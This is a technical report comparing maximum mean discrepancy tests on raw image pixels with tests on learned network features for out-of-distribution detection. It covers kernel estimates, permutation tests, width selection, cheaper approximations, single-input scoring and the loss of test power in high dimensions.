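# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with maximum mean discrepancy on raw data, compared with learned features

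## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and how raw data and features differ

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising data that come from a different source than the data a machine-learning model learned from. Statisticians call this source a distribution, and it determines how likely each input is. Inputs that follow the distribution of the training data, or of another reference set that the user picks, are in-distribution (ID), while inputs that follow a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). An image classifier's error rate on held-back examples is a guide to later use only if later inputs come from the same distribution. A classifier of food photographs, for example, will return the name of a dish even for a selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the selfie as an example of an input that a trustworthy system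 should reject or pass on to a person.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed the problem of predicting whether a test example given to a neural network comes from a different distribution than the training data. Closely related problems, including anomaly detection, outlier detection and novelty detection, are older.

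### Kinds of shift

A new input can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a photograph of a butterfly is a semantic shift because it fits none of the classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift because the image has changed but the correct label is still "dog". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so a single photograph can show both.

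Covariate shift and semantic shift both change p(x), the distribution of inputs x. Covariate shift does so without changing the set of labels. Semantic shift adds labels, which also changes p(x), as Yang and colleagues point out. Comparing inputs without their labels can therefore, in principle, detect either shift.

Researchers disagree about which of these shifts counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that much of the field uses, treats the blurred dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label it correctly. This report follows the wider usage, in which both kinds of shift produce OOD data. A pixel-based method that reacts to blur is therefore correct under the definition used here, but raises a false alarm under the narrower one.

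OOD data also vary in how far they lie from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a wolf is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sort whole image sets this way. Their near sets for CIFAR-10 show distinct objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while their far sets contain digits, textures and scenery, which differ both in meaning and in low-level statistics such as the spread of pixel values. The 1,000 classes of the larger ImageNet set are too diverse for sorting by meaning, so there they call a set "near" if existing detectors perform poorly on it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this practice. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) instead uses distance in a network's feature space. Neither rule measures how close two sets are pixel by pixel, and a set that is "near" for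 a network may be easy to tell apart from the training data in the raw values.

### The image sets

Most of the experiments on raw pixels and features draw on a handful of public collections.

- MNIST holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels each. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, split it into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.
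- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that run from airplane and bird to ship and truck, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. A sister set, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes, wolf and butterfly among them.
- CIFAR-10.1 is a set of about 2,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as they could.
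- SVHN holds digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, in colour and at 32 by 32 pixels, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing, as MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* records.
- ImageNet, in its usual 1,000-class version, has 1.2 million training photographs, far more varied than those in the other sets.

### A shifted batch and an odd input

Out-of-distribution detection can mean checking whether a single input belongs to a distribution or whether a whole collection has shifted, and CIFAR-10.1 illustrates the difference. Recht and colleagues built it from the same source of web images as CIFAR-10, using the same search keywords in the same proportions. They followed the original labelling instructions, removed near-duplicates and tried to avoid images that would look foreign to CIFAR-10. Even so, deep classifiers lost 4 to 10 percentage points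 of accuracy on the new set, with many falling from about 93% to about 85%. The collection had shifted a little, although it would be hard to find a single image that does not belong.

Set-level detection uses a two-sample test to decide whether a batch as a whole comes from a different distribution. Given a reference sample from a distribution P and a new sample from an unknown distribution Q, it tests the hypothesis P = Q against P ≠ Q. Single-input detection decides separately whether each input x is out of distribution, usually by computing a score s(x) and flagging the input if the score passes a threshold. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) formulate both as hypothesis tests in *Combine and Conquer*, but the hypotheses differ, and answering one does not answer the other. Rabanser and colleagues state that their set-level tests cannot determine whether any given sample is in or out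 of distribution.

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of a batch that has shifted though none of its members is unusual. The makers of a diagnostic model validate it on images from many hospitals, but clinics then use it mostly where image quality is poor. Each new image resembles some of the validation images, but a larger share are of poor quality, which changes the model's average accuracy. A detector that examines one input at a time cannot find this shift, because no single image is atypical. The formal definition of OOD by Zhang and colleagues excludes such cases because it requires a region that holds almost all of the OOD distribution's probability and almost none of the ID distribution's.

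A single-input detector can also succeed where a set-level test fails. Suppose the incoming data follow the mixture Q = (1 − β)P + βV, where V is some foreign distribution and β is 0.001. A batch of 500 will often contain no foreign input, so a set-level test has almost no evidence that Q differs from P. A good single-input detector can still catch a foreign input when one arrives.

Dadalto and colleagues build a batch test out of a single-input score by scoring every item in both samples and comparing the two lists of scores. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that scores designed for single inputs often miss changes in the population and are slow on large batches.

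When a score responds to a shift, the same score can be excellent at detecting that shift in batches and nearly useless on single images. Suppose the score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 on ID inputs and 0.2 on shifted ones. A random shifted input then outscores a random ID input only 56% of the time. If we instead compare the average score of 500 shifted inputs with that of 500 ID inputs, the expected difference is still 0.2, but its standard error is √(2/500), or about 0.063, so the difference is a little over three standard errors. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect this shift in about 88% of trials.

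### How to measure success

A test on sets of inputs is judged by its false positive rate and its power. The false positive rate is the probability of a positive result when both samples come from the same distribution. The user fixes this rate in advance at the significance level α, usually 0.05. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that exists. It grows with the number of inputs, so a power figure means little without the sample size. A high detection rate also means little if the false positive rate is too high.

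For single inputs the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from sliding the threshold over all its values and plotting the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the area a direct reading, with higher scores for inputs that look more OOD:

AUROC = P(s(x_OOD) > s(x_ID)) + ½ P(s(x_OOD) = s(x_ID)),

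where x_OOD and x_ID are random inputs of the two kinds. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same work notes that if one knew both densities, the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density would be the best possible score. Nobody knows the OOD density in practice, and detectors are so many substitutes for that ratio.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, so researchers also report the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. When OOD is the class to detect, as in Zhang and colleagues, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Much of the literature instead treats ID as the positive class, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues,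 2022). FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. Switching the positive class doesn't change the AUROC, but it generally changes the FPR95, so FPR95 figures are not comparable across the two conventions.

AUROC and FPR95 both depend heavily on how far the OOD data is from the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reaches an AUROC of 0.918 and an FPR95 of 37% against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set. Against MNIST, a far-OOD set, its AUROC is 1.000 and its FPR95 is zero. A good result on a far-OOD set is therefore weak evidence of good near-OOD performance.

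Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested both set-level and single-input detection on the same shift. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and then gave them images of matching classes from another. Set-level tests generally detected the shift more often as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, and one detected it reliably even at 16. Six single-input detectors reached AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, with FPR95 between 0.83 and 0.88. All of these methods used a trained network's features or outputs, so the gap can't be explained by some methods using raw pixels.

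### From 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features

Raw data are inputs as recorded, before any network has processed them. For a table they are the column entries, and for a text the characters. For a 32 by 32 colour image they are 3,072 numbers, because each of the 1,024 positions has a red, a green and a blue intensity. The binary version of CIFAR-10 stores each image as a list of the 1,024 red values row by row, then the green values, then the blue.

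A neural network converts the list in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, mostly by weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right class the highest score on most training images. The numbers at any layer before the last are learned features, and detection methods most often use those from the penultimate layer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) split the network into two functions: e(x), which maps the image to these features, and the final layer c, which maps the features to one score per class. ResNet-18, a common network of modest size that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, converts an image's 3,072 numbers to 512 features and then to 10 class scores.

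Distances between images behave differently in pixel space and feature space. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes many of its 3,072 values, though a viewer would hardly notice. Photographs of two dogs on different lawns may have few pixel values in common and still have similar features, because the network was trained to give them the same label.

### Reasons to prefer one or the other

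Using raw data is practical because it requires no training. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions, computed from average similarities within and between two samples. A user can compute it on raw data before any model exists, and for kinds of data that no available network suits.

Let f be any fixed map from inputs to features. If the distributions of f(x) under P and Q differ, then P and Q must differ. But P and Q can also differ when the feature distributions are equal, because f can send many different inputs to the same features. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct for any reduction of the data, but expect them to be very rare without an adversary. Li and colleagues are less optimistic. Training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so the network may give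 a dog features typical of trucks. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a simpler example in which a few black pixels stand out in the image but have almost no effect on the features.

Raw data has many dimensions, and Rabanser and colleagues note that kernel tests such as MMD lose much of their power as dimension grows. A difference confined to a small part of an image can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation elsewhere. Raw values reflect harmless changes in lighting or compression as well as harmful ones. Dadalto and colleagues observe that mild corruptions can shift the inputs without affecting a classifier's performance, and users who get an alarm for each one will soon turn the detector off. The last layers of a trained model already provide a much shorter description of what the model uses to decide, so Bar-Shalom and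 colleagues regard them as a natural place to run the test. Whether that description keeps the part that changed depends on the shift. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues use the test on raw pixels as the default baseline for judging any dimensionality reduction.

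## How maximum mean discrepancy compares sets and single inputs

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The method needs only a way to compute how similar any two inputs are, so the inputs can be raw pixel values, rows of a table or features from a network.

### From a similarity to a distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two inputs. The most popular one is the Gaussian kernel,

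k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers and σ is a width that the user sets. Two identical inputs have similarity 1. Inputs one width apart have similarity 0.61, and at three widths the similarity has dropped to 0.01. The Laplace kernel uses the distance itself in the exponent instead of its square, so its similarity falls off more slowly at long range.

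To be a kernel in this sense, k must be positive definite, which guarantees that k(x, y) equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some map φ into a vector space. For the Gaussian kernel, this space has infinitely many dimensions, but there is no need to compute φ because every quantity below depends on φ only through k.

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function

μ_P(t) = E k(t, X), with X drawn from P.

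Its value at t is the average similarity between t and inputs from P, so it is high where P puts many inputs near t. The MMD between P and Q is the distance between their mean embeddings, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Squaring it and multiplying out gives an expression in kernel values only:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q.

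The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the discrepancy is the largest difference between the mean of a function f under P and its mean under Q, over all f in the kernel's vector space with length at most 1. The function that attains this maximum is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q, and it shows where the two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between.

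The kernel determines which differences between P and Q the MMD can detect. With k(x, y) = xy on single numbers, the squared MMD is the squared difference of the two means, so it misses any change that leaves the mean the same. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects changes in variance but misses changes in the shape of the tails. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, so the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels can therefore detect any shift in principle, though this can take a very large number of inputs. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) covers how such tests weaken in high dimensions.

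### Estimating the distance from two samples

Nobody knows P and Q themselves, so the expectations have to come from samples. Given x_1, …, x_m from P and y_1, …, y_n from Q, the unbiased estimate is

[1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / (mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

The first term is the average similarity between different members of the first sample, and the second term is the same average for the second sample. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between members of one sample and members of the other. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the estimate is close to zero. If they come from different distributions, inputs are more similar on average to members of their own sample than to members of the other, and the estimate is positive.

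The first two sums leave out the comparison of each input with itself. Under a Gaussian kernel, that comparison always gives 1, so including it would push the estimate upwards. A biased version includes it and is never negative. The unbiased version can fall below zero, even though the quantity it estimates cannot.

For the sets {0, 1} and {3, 4} with σ = 1, the kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). Each set has one pair, at distance 1, with similarity exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The four cross pairs are 0 and 3 (0.011), 0 and 4 (0.0003), 1 and 3 (0.135), and 1 and 4 (0.011), with an average of 0.039. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.13. This looks like a large difference because a Gaussian kernel cannot give an estimate above 2, but whether it is evidence of one depends on what estimates chance alone would produce.

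### The permutation test

If P = Q, the labels "first sample" and "second sample" are arbitrary, so every way of dividing the pooled inputs into two sets of the original sizes is equally likely. A permutation test therefore recomputes the estimate for each division. The p-value is the share of all divisions, including the original, whose estimate is at least as large as the original's.

Four points split into two pairs in only three ways:

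| Division | Sum of the two within-set averages | Twice the cross average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 1.21 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 0.14 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.02 | 0.67 | −0.65 |

Each split can be labelled in two ways, which makes six divisions. The real division and the same split with the labels swapped give 1.13, so the p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with two points in each set. With three points in each set, there are 20 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four points in each, there are 70 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

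Batches of realistic size have too many divisions to try them all, so a program draws a few hundred or thousand at random and adds the real division to the list. With 999 random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Choi and Kim (2024) point out in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* that both versions keep the false positive rate at or below α for any sample size. This is the main advantage of permutation tests over thresholds that hold only for large samples. Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that are valid for every distribution and sample size without reshuffling, but they call them conservative, and a conservative threshold misses shifts that a permutation test would catch.

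The test gains power with more data because chance variation shrinks faster when nothing has changed. With n inputs in each sample, the estimate varies around zero by an amount of order 1/n if P = Q. If P ≠ Q, it varies around the true squared MMD by an amount of order 1/√n. From these facts Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, obtain an approximation for the power:

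power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD² / σ₁ − r / (√n · σ₁) ).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r is the threshold for n times the estimate, and σ₁/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate when P ≠ Q. For large n the first term dominates, so power depends on the ratio MMD²/σ₁. The size of the MMD alone therefore doesn't predict power well. For example, multiplying every kernel value by 10 also multiplies the squared MMD, σ₁ and r by 10, so power doesn't change.

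However, the test needs a batch of inputs. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that it usually requires at least 50 inputs and at least 1,000 rounds of computation per batch, and gives this as a reason to look for other methods.

### Setting the width

The width σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The estimate tends to zero if σ is very small, because each input then resembles only itself, or very large, because all inputs then look alike. For the sets {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the estimate is 1.13 at σ = 1, but 0.08 at σ = 10 and less than 0.00001 at σ = 0.2.

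The median heuristic is a compromise that sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled sample. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still describes it as a common choice. The points 0, 1, 3 and 4 have pairwise distances 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so σ = 2.5 and the estimate becomes 0.86. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies σ and the distances by the same factor, so the estimate does not change. A permutation test reshuffles the points but keeps the same pooled sample, so σ stays the same and the false positive rate remains under control.

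Two versions of the median heuristic are in use. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) defines H as the median of the squared distances and sets σ = √(H/2), but notes that other authors use √H. Two points at the median distance have similarity 0.37 under the first version and 0.61 under the second. Two papers that both report using "the median heuristic" may therefore be using different kernels.

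Garreau and colleagues compared the width given by the median heuristic with the width that maximises the power criterion, for one-dimensional normal distributions. When the mean shifted a lot, the two widths were almost identical, which they could not explain. When the variance changed, the median heuristic gave a width too large for the scale of the change, although this mattered little for small changes. They suspect that the heuristic generally picks too large a width when the two distributions overlap heavily. This is a concern for out-of-distribution detection because shifts with heavy overlap are the hardest to detect.

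On raw images, the median heuristic gives a width that is large compared with the variation in any one pixel. If each of d coordinates has standard deviation s, the expected squared distance between a point from P and a point from Q is 2s²d plus the squared distance between the two means. The width is then roughly s√(2d), as *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) shows. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 78 times the standard deviation of a single value. The same paper notes that narrower widths typically reduce the power to detect shifts in the mean.

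A user can instead choose the width that maximises the estimated ratio MMD²/σ₁ on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. Choi and Kim note that splitting the data usually reduces power, because the test has fewer inputs. Even the best width can fit poorly, because a Gaussian kernel applies the same width everywhere, while dense regions of the data may need a smaller width than sparse ones. Liu and colleagues use this argument to support deep kernels, which compute similarity partly on the outputs of a trained network.

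### The cost, and a cheaper approximation

The estimate compares every input with every other. For N pooled inputs of d numbers each, the computation grows as N²d, according to *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025). A program running a permutation test can store the N × N table of kernel values and add up its entries in different groupings, so it doesn't repeat the N²d computation for each division of the inputs. But the table becomes an obstacle as N grows. For 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, it has ten billion entries, half of them duplicates, and each takes 3,072 subtractions to compute.

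Gretton and colleagues offer a version whose computing time grows only in proportion to N. It averages k(x_1, x_2) + k(y_1, y_2) − k(x_1, y_2) − k(x_2, y_1) over separate groups of two inputs from each sample. Because it never compares inputs from different groups, a program can discard each group after use, which suits data streams. The estimate is noisier for the same number of inputs, so the method makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time is limited.

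Random Fourier features keep all the inputs and approximate the kernel instead. They rest on a theorem of Bochner, by which any continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, and equals 1 when x = y, is an average of cosines:

k(x, y) = E cos(ω · (x − y)),

where ω is a random vector of frequencies. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each coordinate of ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. The approximation then takes three steps:

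1. Draw R frequency vectors ω_1, …, ω_R.
2. For each input x, compute cos(ω_r · x) and sin(ω_r · x) for every r, and divide by √R. This turns x into 2R numbers.
3. Average these numbers over each sample. The squared distance between the two averages approximates the squared MMD.

Using random Fourier features takes a number of operations proportional to NRd, where N is the number of images, R the number of frequencies and d the number of values per image. With 100,000 images and 1,000 frequencies, this is about 50 times fewer operations than comparing all pairs. The frequencies are drawn at random without training, so these are not learned features.

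The full MMD with a Gaussian kernel compares two distributions at every frequency. The approximation compares them at only R frequencies, so it can miss a difference, because two different distributions can agree on a whole range of frequencies. Choi and Kim prove that for any fixed R there are infinitely many pairs of distinct distributions for which the test's power stays barely above α, however large the samples. If R increases with the sample size, even arbitrarily slowly, the power against any fixed difference tends to 1. They also show that, for sufficiently smooth distributions, the approximate test can match the full test's rate of detection in less than quadratic time.

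### Scoring one input at a time

Gretton and colleagues describe outlier detection as, in a way, a two-sample test whose second sample has one member. The unbiased estimate breaks down here, because a single input has no pairs to average over. The definition itself still works if Q is the distribution that always returns x. Then Y and Y′ both equal x, and

MMD²(x, P) = k(x, x) − 2μ_P(x) + E k(X, X′).

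The last term is the same for every x. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so the score depends on x only through μ_P(x), the average similarity of x to the reference data. The score falls as this average rises.

A kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate, places a small bump on each reference point and averages the bumps to estimate the density at x. If the bumps are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the estimate is

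p̂(x) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · (1/m) Σ_i k(x_i, x),

which is the sample version of μ_P(x) times a constant. Single-input MMD with a Gaussian kernel therefore ranks inputs exactly as a kernel density estimate of the same width does, with the highest MMD going to the lowest density. The two have the same AUROC on any data. The same holds for the Laplace kernel and for other non-negative kernels that depend only on x − y and have a finite integral.

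This score therefore fails wherever a fixed-width density estimate fails. A point at a given distance from its neighbours may be normal in a sparse region and odd in a dense one, but a Gaussian kernel gives the same similarity in both. In *Isolation Distributional Kernel*, Ting, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that anomaly detectors built on Gaussian mean embeddings performed poorly, and attributed this to that property. Their alternative draws spheres around randomly chosen data points, each reaching to the nearest other chosen point, and measures similarity by how often two inputs fall in the same sphere. The spheres are larger where data are sparse, so the similarity adjusts to the local density.

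A more basic problem arises when the new data lie in the middle of the old. Let P be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), keep σ = 1, and let every OOD input equal 0. The average similarity of a point x to P is

μ_P(x) = exp(−x²/4) / √2,

and E k(X, X′) = 1/√3 = 0.577. For the OOD set as a whole, the squared MMD from P is 1 − 2 × 0.707 + 0.577, or about 0.16, whereas a set that follows P has a squared MMD of 0. With 50 points in each sample, the estimate for a matching set has a standard deviation of about 0.015, and the estimate for the OOD set varies around 0.16 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A batch of 50 is thus plenty to reveal this shift.

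When inputs are scored one at a time, each OOD input also gets 0.16, but an ordinary ID input gets 0.48 at x = 1 and 1.06 at x = 2. The score is lowest at x = 0, where all the OOD inputs lie, so practically every ID input scores higher than every OOD input, and the AUROC is 0. A threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs would flag those beyond 1.96 on either side and accept every OOD input.

The number 0.16 is the same in both cases, but what it should be compared with is different. Averaged over inputs Y from Q, the single-input score equals

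MMD²(P, Q) + [1 − E k(Y, Y′)].

The bracketed term measures how spread out Q is. For the ID inputs, the MMD is 0 and the bracketed term is 0.42. For the OOD inputs, the MMD is 0.16 and the bracketed term is 0, because these inputs are all alike. The set-level test removes this term by comparing the new inputs with one another, which a single-input score cannot do. The evidence of a shift is that the OOD inputs resemble each other too closely.

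Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use nearly the same example, with OOD data from N(0, ε²) for a small ε. At ε = 0.1, the AUROC of the density score is still only 0.06. They argue that low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier, but that OOD data need not consist of outliers. In high dimensions, a region of high density can also contain almost no samples. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet almost all its samples lie about 55 units away. A density score would therefore rate an input at the origin as typical.

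The same pattern appears in photographs. Zhang and Wischik describe an experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a generative model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images and found that it gave higher densities to the house numbers of SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to SVHN having roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, as in the one-dimensional case. Their densities came from a deep network, not a kernel average over pixels, so the result gives good reason to suspect that single-input MMD fails on this pair but doesn't prove it. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, report that more elaborate statistics based on the likelihoods of individual images also fail, and that detection is more robust when it uses dependencies between the images in a batch.

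A different kernel can improve the single-input score in this example. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) treats one input as the hardest case of a test on n inputs, and considers the kernel log p(x) · log p(y), where p is a density model trained on the reference data. The MMD is then the absolute difference between the average log density of the new inputs and that of the reference data, so an input can be suspicious because its density is too high or too low. With P = N(0, 1), the score of a single input is |x² − 1|/2. The OOD point 0 gets 0.5, the ID point 1 gets 0, and the AUROC rises from 0 to 0.84. But this kernel is not characteristic, so it can miss some shifts entirely. If every OOD input equalled 1 instead of 0, the score would be 0 for each input and for the whole set, however many inputs were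 tested.

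## Theory: what a kernel distance on raw data can detect

Because a Gaussian or Laplace kernel gives an MMD of zero only if P = Q, a permutation test on raw pixels is consistent, meaning that for any fixed P and Q that differ, its power tends to 1 as the samples grow. However, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) note in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that P and Q can differ and still be arbitrarily similar, so no general formula for the power can exist. For any given sample size, there are shifts that the test will almost always miss.

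### Differences that features erase or enlarge

A feature map can erase a difference between two distributions but cannot create one. A map that returns a single number nearly always erases some differences. Jaziri and colleagues prove that if a score s(x) often gives different inputs the same value, then at least two distributions other than P give the score exactly the same distribution as P does. The proof moves probability between inputs that share a score. For example, let P be the standard normal distribution and let s(x) = x². If Q keeps only the positive half of P, with its density doubled, then s has the same distribution under P and Q, so no amount of data can separate them using s alone.

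This also applies to scores computed from raw data. Single-input MMD reduces an image to one number, so some shifts leave the distribution of that number unchanged. Set-level MMD avoids this problem by also comparing the new inputs with one another.

Features can also enlarge a difference. Jaziri and colleagues give the example of adversarial images, which have almost the same pixels as ordinary ones but very different features. A map that discards irrelevant variation can also raise the power of the test by increasing the squared MMD relative to the standard deviation of its estimate. Liu and colleagues illustrate how the choice of kernel affects power with two distributions, P and Q, that are each a mixture of nine normal clusters. The cluster centres are the same in both, but the clusters of P are round while those of Q have various other shapes. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions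 alike and needs many samples to tell P from Q, while a kernel that adapts to the shape of each cluster needs fewer.

Their learned kernel combines features with raw data:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network, κ is a simple kernel on its features, q is a characteristic kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Because ε is positive, some of the raw-data kernel always remains, so the MMD is still zero only if P = Q. Using features from a network trained for another task doesn't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues warn that it works only if those features suit the difference between P and Q, which is hard to know in advance.

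### How power falls with dimension

MMD tests can lose power in high dimensions even though the error in estimating the squared MMD is of order 1/√n in any dimension. The test has to distinguish the MMD from zero, which is harder if the MMD shrinks as the dimension grows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues wrote *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* to correct the belief that MMD tests work well in high dimensions, which was based partly on this error rate.

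Another reason was the choice of simulated shifts. Suppose P is a normal distribution centred at the origin, with variance 1 in each of d coordinates, and Q is the same distribution with its mean moved by 1, either in the first coordinate only or in every coordinate. Gretton and colleagues moved every coordinate and found that power fell only slowly as d grew. But when every coordinate moves, each added dimension adds evidence of the shift, so the problem gets easier.

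Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives fair if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q stays constant as the dimension d grows. This divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over inputs x from P, and it measures the average evidence one input provides that it came from P and not from Q. For two normal distributions with independent coordinates of standard deviation s and means that differ by the vector δ, the divergence is ‖δ‖²/(2s²). If s = 1, shifting the mean of the first coordinate by 1 gives ½ in any dimension, while shifting the means of all the coordinates by 1 gives d/2. Against fair alternatives, power fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried.

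Their calculation for the mean shift shows why. Write Ψ = ‖δ‖/s for the size of the shift relative to the spread of one coordinate. With a Gaussian kernel whose width grows like √d, as the median heuristic prescribes,

MMD² ≈ Ψ² / (e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For Ψ = 1, this is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.00012 in 3,072 dimensions. If the width grows more slowly than √d, the MMD falls exponentially with d.

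The number of samples needed grows more slowly than these figures suggest, because chance variation in the estimate also shrinks, roughly like 1/√d. For n inputs in each sample and a small shift, Ramdas and colleagues derive

power ≈ Φ( nΨ²/√(8d) − z ),

where z is 1.645 for a false positive rate of 5%. To keep the power constant for a fixed shift, n must grow like √d. Going from 10 dimensions to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes √307.2, or about 17, times as many samples.

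The approximation is rough in 10 dimensions, where a detectable shift is no longer small in the sense the formula requires. A fuller version accounts for the extra variation the shift causes. For Ψ = 0.5 and a power of 80%, it gives about 120 inputs per sample in 10 dimensions and about 1,590 in 3,072 dimensions, which is 13 times as many.

A shift that changes only the variance of one coordinate is even harder to detect in high dimensions. According to Reddi and colleagues, the squared MMD for such a shift shrinks like 1/d² under the median heuristic. Since the chance variation shrinks only like 1/√d, the required sample should grow roughly like d^1.5, or more than 5,000-fold between 10 and 3,072 dimensions.

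Other tests also lose power against mean shifts. Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test can do better in the worst case if the coordinates are independent with equal variance and the direction of the shift is unknown. They also prove that the Gaussian MMD has the same power as a test designed only for mean shifts. This second proof requires a kernel width well above the one the median heuristic gives, but their simulations suggest that the result also holds with the median heuristic.

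Knowing the direction changes the picture. If the user knew which coordinate had shifted, a one-sided comparison of its two averages would need about 50 inputs per sample for the same Ψ = 0.5 and 80% power, in any dimension. Features can supply part of this knowledge. Suppose a linear map reduces d coordinates to d′ and keeps a share ρ of Ψ². By the formula above, it increases power if

ρ > √(d′/d).

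A map from 3,072 values to 512 improves the test if it keeps more than 41% of the squared shift. A randomly chosen projection keeps only d′/d of it on average, here 17%, so it usually makes the test worse. Reducing the number of values therefore helps only when the resulting features retain enough of the shift. Such thresholds only illustrate the trade-off, because a trained network is not linear and its features are not independent.

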